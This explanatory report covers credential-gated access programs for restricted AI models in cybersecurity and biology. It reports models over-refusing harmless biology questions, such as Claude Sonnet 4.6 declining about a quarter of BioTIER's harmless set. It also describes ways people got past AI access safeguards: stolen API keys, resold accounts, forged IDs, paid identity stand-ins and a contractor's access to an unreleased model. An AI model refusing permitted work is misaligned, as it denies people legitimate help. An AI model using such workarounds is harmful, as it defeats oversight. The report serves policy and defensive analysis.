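The companies' documents mostly describe credentials acting in two of the four possible places, the choice of model and the filter around it. Anthropic offers "reduced blocking classifiers" on models that the tiers share. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it sent cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8, according to CyberScoop, while approved organizations could put the same questions to Mythos 5. OpenAI adjusts the safeguards on its general models and reserves its specialized models for Red.

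Neither company has published anything describing a model that has learned to recognize a secret key, as in SudoLM. OpenAI publishes `daybreak_red` in its help pages, so it is not secret, and typing it has no effect unless the server finds that the project has permission. The API key is secret, but it identifies the project to the server, and the model does not need to see it.

OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it reduces refusals on the GPT-6 models. Its server could add an instruction or a secret string to the prompt after checking the account, but ordinary code would still make the access decision. This has a practical advantage over a key trained into the model, because an administrator can add or remove a user in minutes without retraining. But the restricted knowledge usually stays in the public model, so the access tiers have the same weaknesses as the classifiers.

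### Enrollment, blocks and review times

Glasswing had about 200 member organizations after the June expansion. Anthropic estimated at the time that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The program pages give no totals for the Cyber Verification Program or Daybreak, so it is unclear how many of the rest those two programs have reached.

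The programs also shared several early members. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were all Glasswing launch partners and were among the 17 participants that OpenAI named in April. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new source of competitive advantage, with AI companies helping decide which defenders get the best tools.

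Approval can be quick. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) in the morning, and the researcher had approval that afternoon. Anthropic's target review time was two business days for the first program, then seven in October. It is now two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, though Anthropic warns that high demand is causing delays. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait. Neither company publishes how long reviews actually take.

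Approved users still run into refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that its first program would sometimes reject eligible applicants and might block approved users' legitimate work, and it repeats the warning about blocks for the new tiers. OpenAI tells approved users to expect some refusals even with Red. Security researcher Andre Boyle called Anthropic's first program broken in an essay listed in *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

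Some of these blocks result from setup mistakes, such as using the wrong account or leaving the Daybreak switch off, and others result from the safeguards themselves. Complaints can't show how common either kind is, because people whose access works have little reason to write about it.

### Glasswing's vulnerability counts

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far received a high or critical severity rating. The data come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

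Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can check only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing what they found. The security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of open-source findings with other records. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, the list had grown by 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

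The number of fixes is probably an undercount. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, and developers usually publish such an entry when a repair is ready. Still, slow record-keeping can't fully explain the gap between tens of thousands of findings and a few hundred repairs. Some findings also turned out to be of little value. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

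Attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders fixed serious flaws before attackers could use them. When it launched a new program for infrastructure and open-source software in October, Anthropic (2026) accepted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June, it had already identified verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

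These counts are evidence that defenders benefit from access. They are weaker evidence of how much of that benefit required restricted access, because the partners might have found many of the same flaws with a public model. They also don't show whether the vetting kept attackers out.

### Wrongful grants and misuse

Neither company has published the figures that would answer that question, such as how many applicants it wrongly approved or how often approved users misused their access. They also haven't published how many applicants they rejected, how many accounts they later removed for misuse, or how often each tier blocks permitted work.

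OpenAI has disclosed one technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked some users to verify their identity again. It did not say how many users were affected or whether any of them were malicious.

Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate the share of malicious users who hold a credential. Whether checking credentials is safer than refusing everyone depends heavily on that share. A company could publish a useful estimate without naming any customers. If it thoroughly rechecked 300 approvals chosen at random and found no mistakes, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all approvals were mistaken. The estimate would cover only mistakes that a second check can detect, and a genuine tester with a harmful purpose might pass both checks. Misuse is harder to measure because the companies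 see the requests but often not what users do with the answers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

The Chinese company Moonshot could not use an access program for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, because anyone can download the model's weights and run them without a credential check. Moonshot therefore removed cyberattack material from the training data, which affects all users. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous Kimi model.

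The removal eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the ability apparently came from other material, such as ordinary programming, which fits Barez and colleagues' argument that deleting documents about exploits may not remove the ability to write exploits. On another benchmark, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises in November, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved more without its safeguards, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use the capability it showed.

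Under Moonshot's choice, the hospital's engineer and the intruder get the same model, which is somewhat worse at hacking, and no credential can restore the lost ability for the engineer. Moonshot could offer a fuller version to verified defenders on its own servers, as OpenAI does with its Cyber models. Either person could try to restore the ability by training the downloaded version on cyberattack material, and Moonshot would have no record of it.

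## Biology programs and the sorting of biological knowledge by risk

Most biological questions involve no owner whose consent could help establish that a request is legitimate. In cybersecurity, a hospital can prove that it owns the file server it wants tested, and its consent largely settles whether writing the exploit is legitimate.

Legitimate and harmful projects can also involve the same steps. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The researchers the company blocked over possible bioweapon work had hidden their location and purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* noted that a single biology request can look perfectly legitimate.

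Mistakes are also harder to reverse in biology than in cybersecurity. Developers can patch a software flaw after a model leaks an exploit for it, but a leaked laboratory protocol keeps working. The closest equivalent to a patch is a vaccine or drug, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, aims to develop a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. Revoking a credential after misuse therefore does less good in biology.

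### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it was at first open only to large US customers, and the company extended it to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and made trusted access, which relies on vetting users, the primary safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors use for signs of misuse. But unlike OpenAI's flagship public models, it has no automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers in real time, so only the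 model's own refusal can keep a malicious approved user from getting such an answer.

The model is only moderately better than the public GPT-5.5. It scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Much of the benefit of approval therefore probably comes from fewer refusals.

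OpenAI admits only organizations. Its *Request access* form requires them to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have procedures for reporting misconduct, name someone responsible for safety, and limit access to staff with an approved need. The person applying must also pass a government ID check.

OpenAI now offers two access tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research offers the newer GPT-6 Rosalind and requires a separate review. Under either tier, organizations cannot give outsiders access through their own products.

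A separate program covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers' use to the work described in their application. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and appoint someone to watch for insider threats. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over prohibited use of their credentials. This gives an organization a financial reason to supervise its staff, which an identity check alone does not provide.

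On May 29, 2026, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors developers working on defenses such as early detection, screening and epidemic modeling. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for US and allied government bodies with approved public health or biodefense missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how the model could help design medical countermeasures, and CEPI has access to it for vaccine development.

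The sponsored developers can use the model for free through the API. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, academic, nonprofit and smaller commercial teams can apply, and projects with a clear plan for sharing their results get priority. Sharing makes sense for an epidemic model, but some defensive findings could help an attacker, so the application form also asks about biosecurity.

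Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

### BioTIER's three risk sets

These programs have to decide which questions anyone may ask and which require approval. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a way to draw that line and use it to test models. The researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and sort questions into three sets:

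| Set | Examples of categories | Prompts | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Obtaining high-risk pathogens, evading DNA-order screening, assessing pandemic potential | 249 | Nobody, except researchers checking that developers have removed the material |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | General virus engineering, measuring pathogens | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
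| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, general or widely known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The researchers then used language models to look for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them. They varied the tone, length and framing so that a model could not do well by only reacting to words such as "dangerous". Labels on each prompt record the type of pathogen, the skill the question suggests, and whether it concerns a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on official control lists).

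Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are deliberately close to the boundary, but the harmless prompts are still generally shorter and less practical than the risky ones. A model that refused requests just because they were long and practical would therefore score better than it should.

Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times, without tools or earlier conversation. Three smaller models voted on whether each response contained the specific information requested. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and a vague one counted as a refusal. The researchers tested four of the models again in July.

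| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9%, then 95.0% in July | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% in July | 95–98% at first |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% in July | About 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B, the strictest open-weight model | 47.1% | About 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% in July | About 98–100% |
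| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often, mainly ones close to the boundary. But Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 percentage points on the risky prompts with almost no change on the harmless ones. An outer filter accounted for none of its refusals in the first test and nearly all of them in July. Better refusals of risky prompts therefore don't always burden ordinary users, although the two kinds of prompt also differed in length and practicality, which may have made them easier to separate.

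A single high-risk theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

An attacker can also choose the most permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts most of the time, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388. The test did not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful, so these numbers are an upper limit on the help available from direct questions. It also left out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, which might get more answers from the strict models.

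The scores provide little evidence of how well credentials work, because Marshall and colleagues tested every model without verifying users. A model that followed the recommended behavior for verified scientists would refuse the first set of questions and answer the second, which would give it a refusal score of 249 / 398, or 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4%, so it refused at least 90% of the second set. A virologist would get little help from it with those questions unless a credential changed its behavior.

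Refusing the highest-risk questions for everyone, as advised, leaves no credential to steal, but it could also hinder defenders, such as people who improve the screening of DNA orders and need to know how someone might evade it. Marshall and colleagues would allow biosecurity researchers who pass extra vetting to access this set, but only to evaluate what a model can still do after developers have tried to remove the knowledge. For the middle set, they suggest keeping questions about select agents restricted even for verified scientists.

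### Checking credentials before training

Another proposal applies the credential check to a model's training data instead of its answers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, are mainly concerned with specialized models that learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. A dataset is a file with a name and a custodian, so ordinary access control suits it well. The researchers propose five biosecurity data levels, based on what a model could learn:

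| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data and needs no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Host range, environmental stability and evasion of detection, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
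| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for families likely to cause human pandemics |

Some evidence suggests that such data matter. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the viruses in BDL-1, and the model did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues then trained it further on sequences from human viruses, and its predictions improved. Leaving data out of a model therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on them. This is the main reason for restricting the data themselves.

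For the most sensitive levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which let scientists use data without taking a copy. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator verifies the researcher's identity and approves the project.
2. The researcher sends code to an isolated computer that holds the data and has no incoming internet connection.
3. The code runs there, and the system logs the job.
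4. The operator checks the results before releasing them. If the job trained a model on highly hazardous data, its weights stay inside.

Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but they don't do large AI training runs this way. For data that researchers may export, the proposal includes access logs, limits on downloads and decoy records that reveal a breach when someone opens them.

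The restrictions would cover only newly created data, so data that is already public would remain available. They would also lapse for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives then. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to an ability to gain it, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach works widely, data at the lower levels may need stronger protection.

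Data levels are also less effective for chat assistants, which learn much of their biology from papers and textbooks. If a model must stay in the research environment, its operator still has to decide who may query it and which answers may leave.

### The 0.85% estimate

In discussing checks on answers, Wybitul takes his figure of 0.85% for pathogen questions from the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. He calls it an upper bound because a well-designed system would restrict only some of those questions. He considers the burden acceptable partly because Götting and colleagues found that leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

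The figure is an upper bound only for pathogen questions that contain his keywords. A question about how two proteins bind may concern a virus without naming one. Restrictions on toxicology, chemistry or hacking would add to the total. The data also come from Claude's users in 2025 or earlier, and virologists who had been refused may already have stopped asking.

The share of conversations that concern pathogens also doesn't show how many people would face a check. Suppose 100,000 people have ten conversations each, a million in all, and 8,500 of those concern pathogens. If 8,500 people had one such conversation each, about one user in 12 would face the check, and many might give up rather than show an ID for a passing question. If all 8,500 conversations came from 850 people who asked about nothing else, fewer than one user in 100 would face the check, but they would face it in every conversation.

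Wybitul compares his figure of 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of queries that Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly refused. Anthropic has since reduced refusals of ordinary traffic to 0.05% in one system, so his figure is now 17 times the comparable rate. However, verifying an identity once is less of a burden than being refused every time.

### Students and researchers without institutions

That holds only for people who can get verified. Individuals can apply for the lowest cybersecurity tier at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI's biology programs require an organization. An independent scientist cannot realistically meet conditions such as separating staff duties and appointing someone to watch for insider threats.

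Large universities can arrange access for their staff. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis, for example, gives researchers GPT-Rosalind through a dedicated workspace. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for smaller groups. Only laboratories at US universities are eligible, and the head of the laboratory or a designated lead must apply. Laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI or a project that qualifies for Rosalind Biodefense.

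A doctoral student can get access through an approved laboratory, but an undergraduate preparing for a virology exam probably can't. The undergraduate mostly needs answers to questions like those in BioTIER's harmless set, which should require no credential. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the questions in that set. Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and students ask many conceptual questions.

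Wybitul recognizes that requiring certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in countries where they are unavailable. He suggests that companies work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these researchers manually. Manual review takes staff time, which is already scarce. OpenAI says it receives too many Rosalind Biodefense applications to give detailed feedback on those it rejects.

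## Stolen, shared and wrongly granted access

Even after careful review of applications, the wrong person can still use an account. Someone can steal a credential, its owner can share or sell it, an applicant can get one with false documents, and a properly vetted person can misuse their own. In each case the credential passes the server's check.

### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Few such failures have been publicly reported for restricted models. The best-known case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking skill. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location from leaked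 information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and it does not appear to have published the outcome.

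If the account is right, nobody had to bypass a login, because the contractor's access was genuine. It is unclear whether the server checked that this contractor could use this particular model. If it did, guessing the location should not have given access to the model.

Every organization that joins an access program adds people and systems that the provider does not control. If each of 200 organizations independently has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

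### Stolen keys

Theft is much better documented for ordinary AI services. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run language models at the victims' expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarizes the findings. Some attackers found valid credentials in public code repositories. In several incidents, the attacker used AI services that the victim had never switched on. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours.

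Criminals also resell stolen access through gateways that pool many keys. One gateway offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. Demand is growing. Google found that average prices for stolen AI credentials more than doubled within the year, according to SecurityBrief US.

Some people steal credentials to generate content that the service forbids, as well as to get free computing. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accuses a network of collecting exposed customer credentials, using them to enter AI services, altering those services and reselling access. The network also gave buyers instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). These are allegations, but a US court allowed Microsoft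 to seize a website the network used.

None of these reports describes a stolen credential for a restricted tier. A stolen key from an approved cybersecurity project would work the same way, but it would also give the thief looser safeguards.

### Resold accounts and false documents

An account's owner may also sell access willingly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although both providers ban use in China. The sellers forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. Many buyers may have no harmful purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the trade to academic demand in regions where researchers cannot buy access officially.

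Resale still makes decomposition harder to detect, because it spreads one attacker's requests across many accounts and mixes them with other people's. In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacking group that used software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

Identity checks have led resellers to look for new sources of accounts. Anthropic may ask a user for an original government ID and a live selfie. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that users of Chinese-language forums discuss services that forge documents with AI but complain about the quality. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350). The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts open. A viral post described paying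 villagers in Sumatra to complete the identity check in person, but nobody has independently confirmed that any of those deals went through.

A paid stand-in is harder to detect than a forgery because the document and the face are both genuine. Persona, the company that runs these checks for Anthropic, analyzed more than 27 million selfies that businesses in many industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. The data cover only failed attempts, so they don't measure how many succeeded.

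The advertised accounts were ordinary. A villager with no security experience would struggle to provide the evidence required for Anthropic's Red Team tier. The Defense tier is more exposed because individuals can join it without such evidence. Anthropic also seems to expect forged evidence, since it asks applicants for links it can check independently, such as public registry entries, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

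### What the new security rules protect against

The companies' own rules give some indication of which failures they fear. Most of the rules address theft.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Main failure addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey on a physical security key, from September 1, 2026 | Individuals in OpenAI's cybersecurity program | Theft of logins |
| API keys that last at most seven days | Anthropic's Defense tier, until December 15, 2026 | Theft of keys |
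| Phishing-resistant login and no API keys, from December 15, 2026 | Anthropic's Defense tier | Theft of logins and keys |
| Background checks on staff | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized tiers | Misuse by vetted people |
| No resale, proxying or use by third parties | OpenAI's government tier | Sharing and resale |

A hardware passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The service keeps the public key, and the user's device keeps the private one. At login, the device signs a random message together with the website's address. A signature given to a fake website therefore does not work on the real one, which defeats ordinary phishing.

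OpenAI also requires one passkey that is stored on a physical security key and cannot be copied. A passkey in a phone or password manager does not qualify. This makes an account harder to steal, and also harder to share, because a seller would have to hand over the device or stay logged in on the buyer's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) adds that the required settings turn off password login and account recovery by email or text message, so a thief who controls someone's email cannot use it to get into the account.

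OpenAI first announced that the rule would start on June 1, but Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives a later date of September 1. OpenAI then gave existing users until October 1. Organizations follow a separate process and can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

A passkey protects the login but not the session that follows. After login, the service issues a session token that accompanies every later request. Gizmodo explains that anyone who copies the token before it expires can take over the session without a password or passkey. OpenAI therefore shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins, but a thief using a copied token might never trigger an alert.

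**Expiring keys.** In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file containing the key but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and then distributed a version of the software that stole users' credentials, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). If the key had expired after seven days, it would have been useless months before the attack.

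The same incident shows that a seven-day limit cannot prevent misuse soon after a theft. Within about four and a half hours of releasing the malicious version, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. If a theft happens at a random point in a key's seven-day life, the thief has 3.5 days left on average. At the rate of the attacker in Google's report, that is enough time for more than five million calls. A credential that lasts an hour would leave an average of 30 minutes, enough for about 31,000 calls.

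This is a good reason for Anthropic's change on December 15. The company recommends workload identity federation, in which a customer's cloud provider confirms a program's identity and the program receives a temporary credential. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account may still be able to request new credentials. One attacker in Google's report did something similar, repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls.

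**Contracts.** Technical rules do little against a customer who chooses to share access, so the companies also rely on penalties. In the terms for its cybersecurity program, OpenAI removes the usual limits on a customer's liability. This should deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller.

### The vetted insider

Background checks address a different danger, an approved person who turns out to be malicious. The 2001 anthrax letters are the standard example from biology. Someone mailed anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, had carried out the attack alone. Ivins had worked there for about two decades, helped develop anthrax vaccines and had permission to handle the bacteria. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors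 could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI relied partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed this evidence. It found the similarities consistent with the FBI's account, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt.

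If the FBI was right, the attacker had a valid credential, real expertise and a legitimate reason to work with the material, so a hardware key or an expiring credential would not have helped. Door records of late-night work in the laboratory became part of the FBI's case years later, but they did not stop the letters. Investigators had earlier focused on another scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated.

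A background check can find a criminal record or a false work history, but it cannot detect a purpose that someone forms later or hides well. Anthropic also depends on customer organizations to carry out the checks, because it only requires them to attest that they do.

### A screening calculation

Since neither company publishes its error rates, the numbers below are hypothetical. Let *N* be the number of applicants, *m* the share who are malicious, *d* the share of malicious applicants that reviewers detect, and *f* the share of legitimate applicants they wrongly reject. Then

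bad grants = *N* × *m* × (1 − *d*);

wrongful rejections = *N* × (1 − *m*) × *f*.

Suppose there are 100,000 applicants, and reviewers detect 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly reject 5% of the others.

| Malicious share of applicants | Bad grants | Wrongful rejections | Malicious share of approved users | Malicious share of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4,995 | 0.01% | 2% |
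| 1% | 100 | 4,950 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,500 | 1.2% | 67% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in every row, yet the number of bad grants rises a hundredfold. The share of applicants who are malicious, or base rate, therefore matters as much as the quality of the review. The base rate is hard for a provider to measure, and it could rise as restricted models improve and attackers have more reason to apply. At the lowest base rate, about 98% of the people the provider turns away are legitimate.

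A single detection rate also hides the insider problem. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 malicious applicants in the middle row have genuine qualifications and clean records. Reviewers have nothing to detect, so they approve all 200. They still catch 90% of the other 800, so total bad grants rise from 100 to 280. Improving detection of those 800 to 99% lowers the total only to 208.

Attackers can also exploit repeated applications, since Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each review independently had a 90% chance of detecting an attacker, seven applications over six weeks would give the attacker a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one approval. Reviewers who remember earlier rejections should do much better, but an attacker who pays a different person to apply each time would look like a new applicant.

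### Revocation and logging

The provider can still limit the harm after wrongly granting access. Suppose the 100 malicious users in the middle row would each misuse their access steadily for a year. Without monitoring, that is 100 × 52 = 5,200 user-weeks of misuse. If the provider reviews its logs weekly and each review has a 20% chance of exposing a given malicious user, that user keeps access for five weeks on average, and the total falls to 500 user-weeks. Raising the detection rate at the application stage from 90% to 99%, with no monitoring, would reduce the total by about as much, to 520 user-weeks.

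Monitoring also produces false alarms. If each weekly review wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 94,050 legitimate users, the first review would flag 94 of them along with 20 malicious users. Automatic revocation would cut off nearly five legitimate users for every malicious one, so a person needs to examine each case before the provider withdraws access.

The benefit of revocation also depends on when the harm occurs. If half the harm comes from the first answers and the rest accumulates evenly over a year, ending access after five weeks prevents only about 45% of it. If the attacker needs only a single laboratory protocol, revocation prevents none of the harm. Logs may then help investigators identify the account holder, but this will be the wrong person if the holder was a paid stand-in.

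## Who should issue credentials

An identity check establishes only who someone is, so a paid stand-in can pass it. A provider also needs to know whether that person is competent, whether they should have access, whether they are the one using the access now, and whether anything has changed since approval. Different organizations can check these things, as they usually do in older licensing systems.

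### Five separate jobs

The table compares Anthropic's cybersecurity program with two older US systems. One governs doctors who prescribe controlled drugs such as morphine, and the other governs scientists who handle select agents.

| Job | Claude for security work | Prescribing morphine | Handling select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Persona, from a government ID | State medical board | FBI, from fingerprints |
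| Attesting competence | Certification and accreditation bodies | Medical school and national exams | The laboratory |
| Deciding eligibility | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | State medical board and the Drug Enforcement Administration | A federal agency, after an FBI background check |
| Checking at the moment of use | The provider's server | The pharmacist | The laboratory's staff and door controls |
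| Revoking | Anthropic, or the customer's administrator | The board or the Drug Enforcement Administration | The federal agency |

No single body can authorize a doctor to obtain morphine for a patient. Anthropic, by contrast, does most of the last three jobs itself. This makes the program quick to run, but if Anthropic makes a mistake in deciding who is eligible, no one else who could catch it may ever see it.

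Anthropic relies on others to judge competence. It accepts several kinds of proof from penetration-testing firms, including full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, and accreditation under CREST, a professional body, or CHECK, a UK government scheme. A company's in-house team can cite staff certificates such as OSCP, which requires a day-long practical hacking exam. These schemes exist mainly to help customers find skilled testers, and a skilled criminal could pass the OSCP exam without cheating.

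Revocation also works better when organizations share information. US hospitals and medical boards report serious disciplinary actions to a national database, so a doctor who loses a license in one state can't easily start practicing again in another. AI companies would need something similar, because someone Anthropic removes for misuse could otherwise apply to OpenAI.

### AI companies

The developer knows better than anyone what its model can do. It also sees the requests and can suspend an account within minutes. But it profits from deciding who gets access, which is a weakness in an issuer. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets AI companies make money from hacking abilities while keeping those abilities from attackers. Some applicants are security vendors whose products compete with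 the developer's own. A developer could favor its best customers or turn away a rival, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish either choice from a careful safety decision.

DNA synthesis companies offer a working precedent. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen both customers and the DNA sequences they order, without waiting for a government to approve each buyer. But a company that refuses an order loses the sale, and the customer may find a supplier with looser screening. AI companies have the same problem, so company screening works best when every serious competitor does it.

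Wybitul would leave the company in charge but have it get most of the evidence from others, such as biosafety certificates for high-risk biology. For moderate risks, he suggests commercial identity services such as Stripe Identity, or institutional systems such as ORCID, a registry of researchers. He puts the cost at under $2 per user. An ORCID record is weaker evidence on its own because anyone can open one and fill in much of it, so the company would have to look for entries that a university had added.

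Verifying a particular virologist's identity is easier than deciding whether they should learn how a virus escapes antibodies. That decision takes an expert's time, and commercial identity services lack the expertise to make it.

### Governments

A government can consult criminal records and intelligence files that companies can't see, and it can prosecute applicants who lie. It can also make its decisions binding on every provider, so a rejected attacker can't just go to another one. The US government became much more involved in access decisions during 2026, although official documents and press reports differ about how much control it has.

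President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It describes a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order states that its section on this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

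Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were now subject to these controls, which covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as users abroad. An official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The export control order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone.

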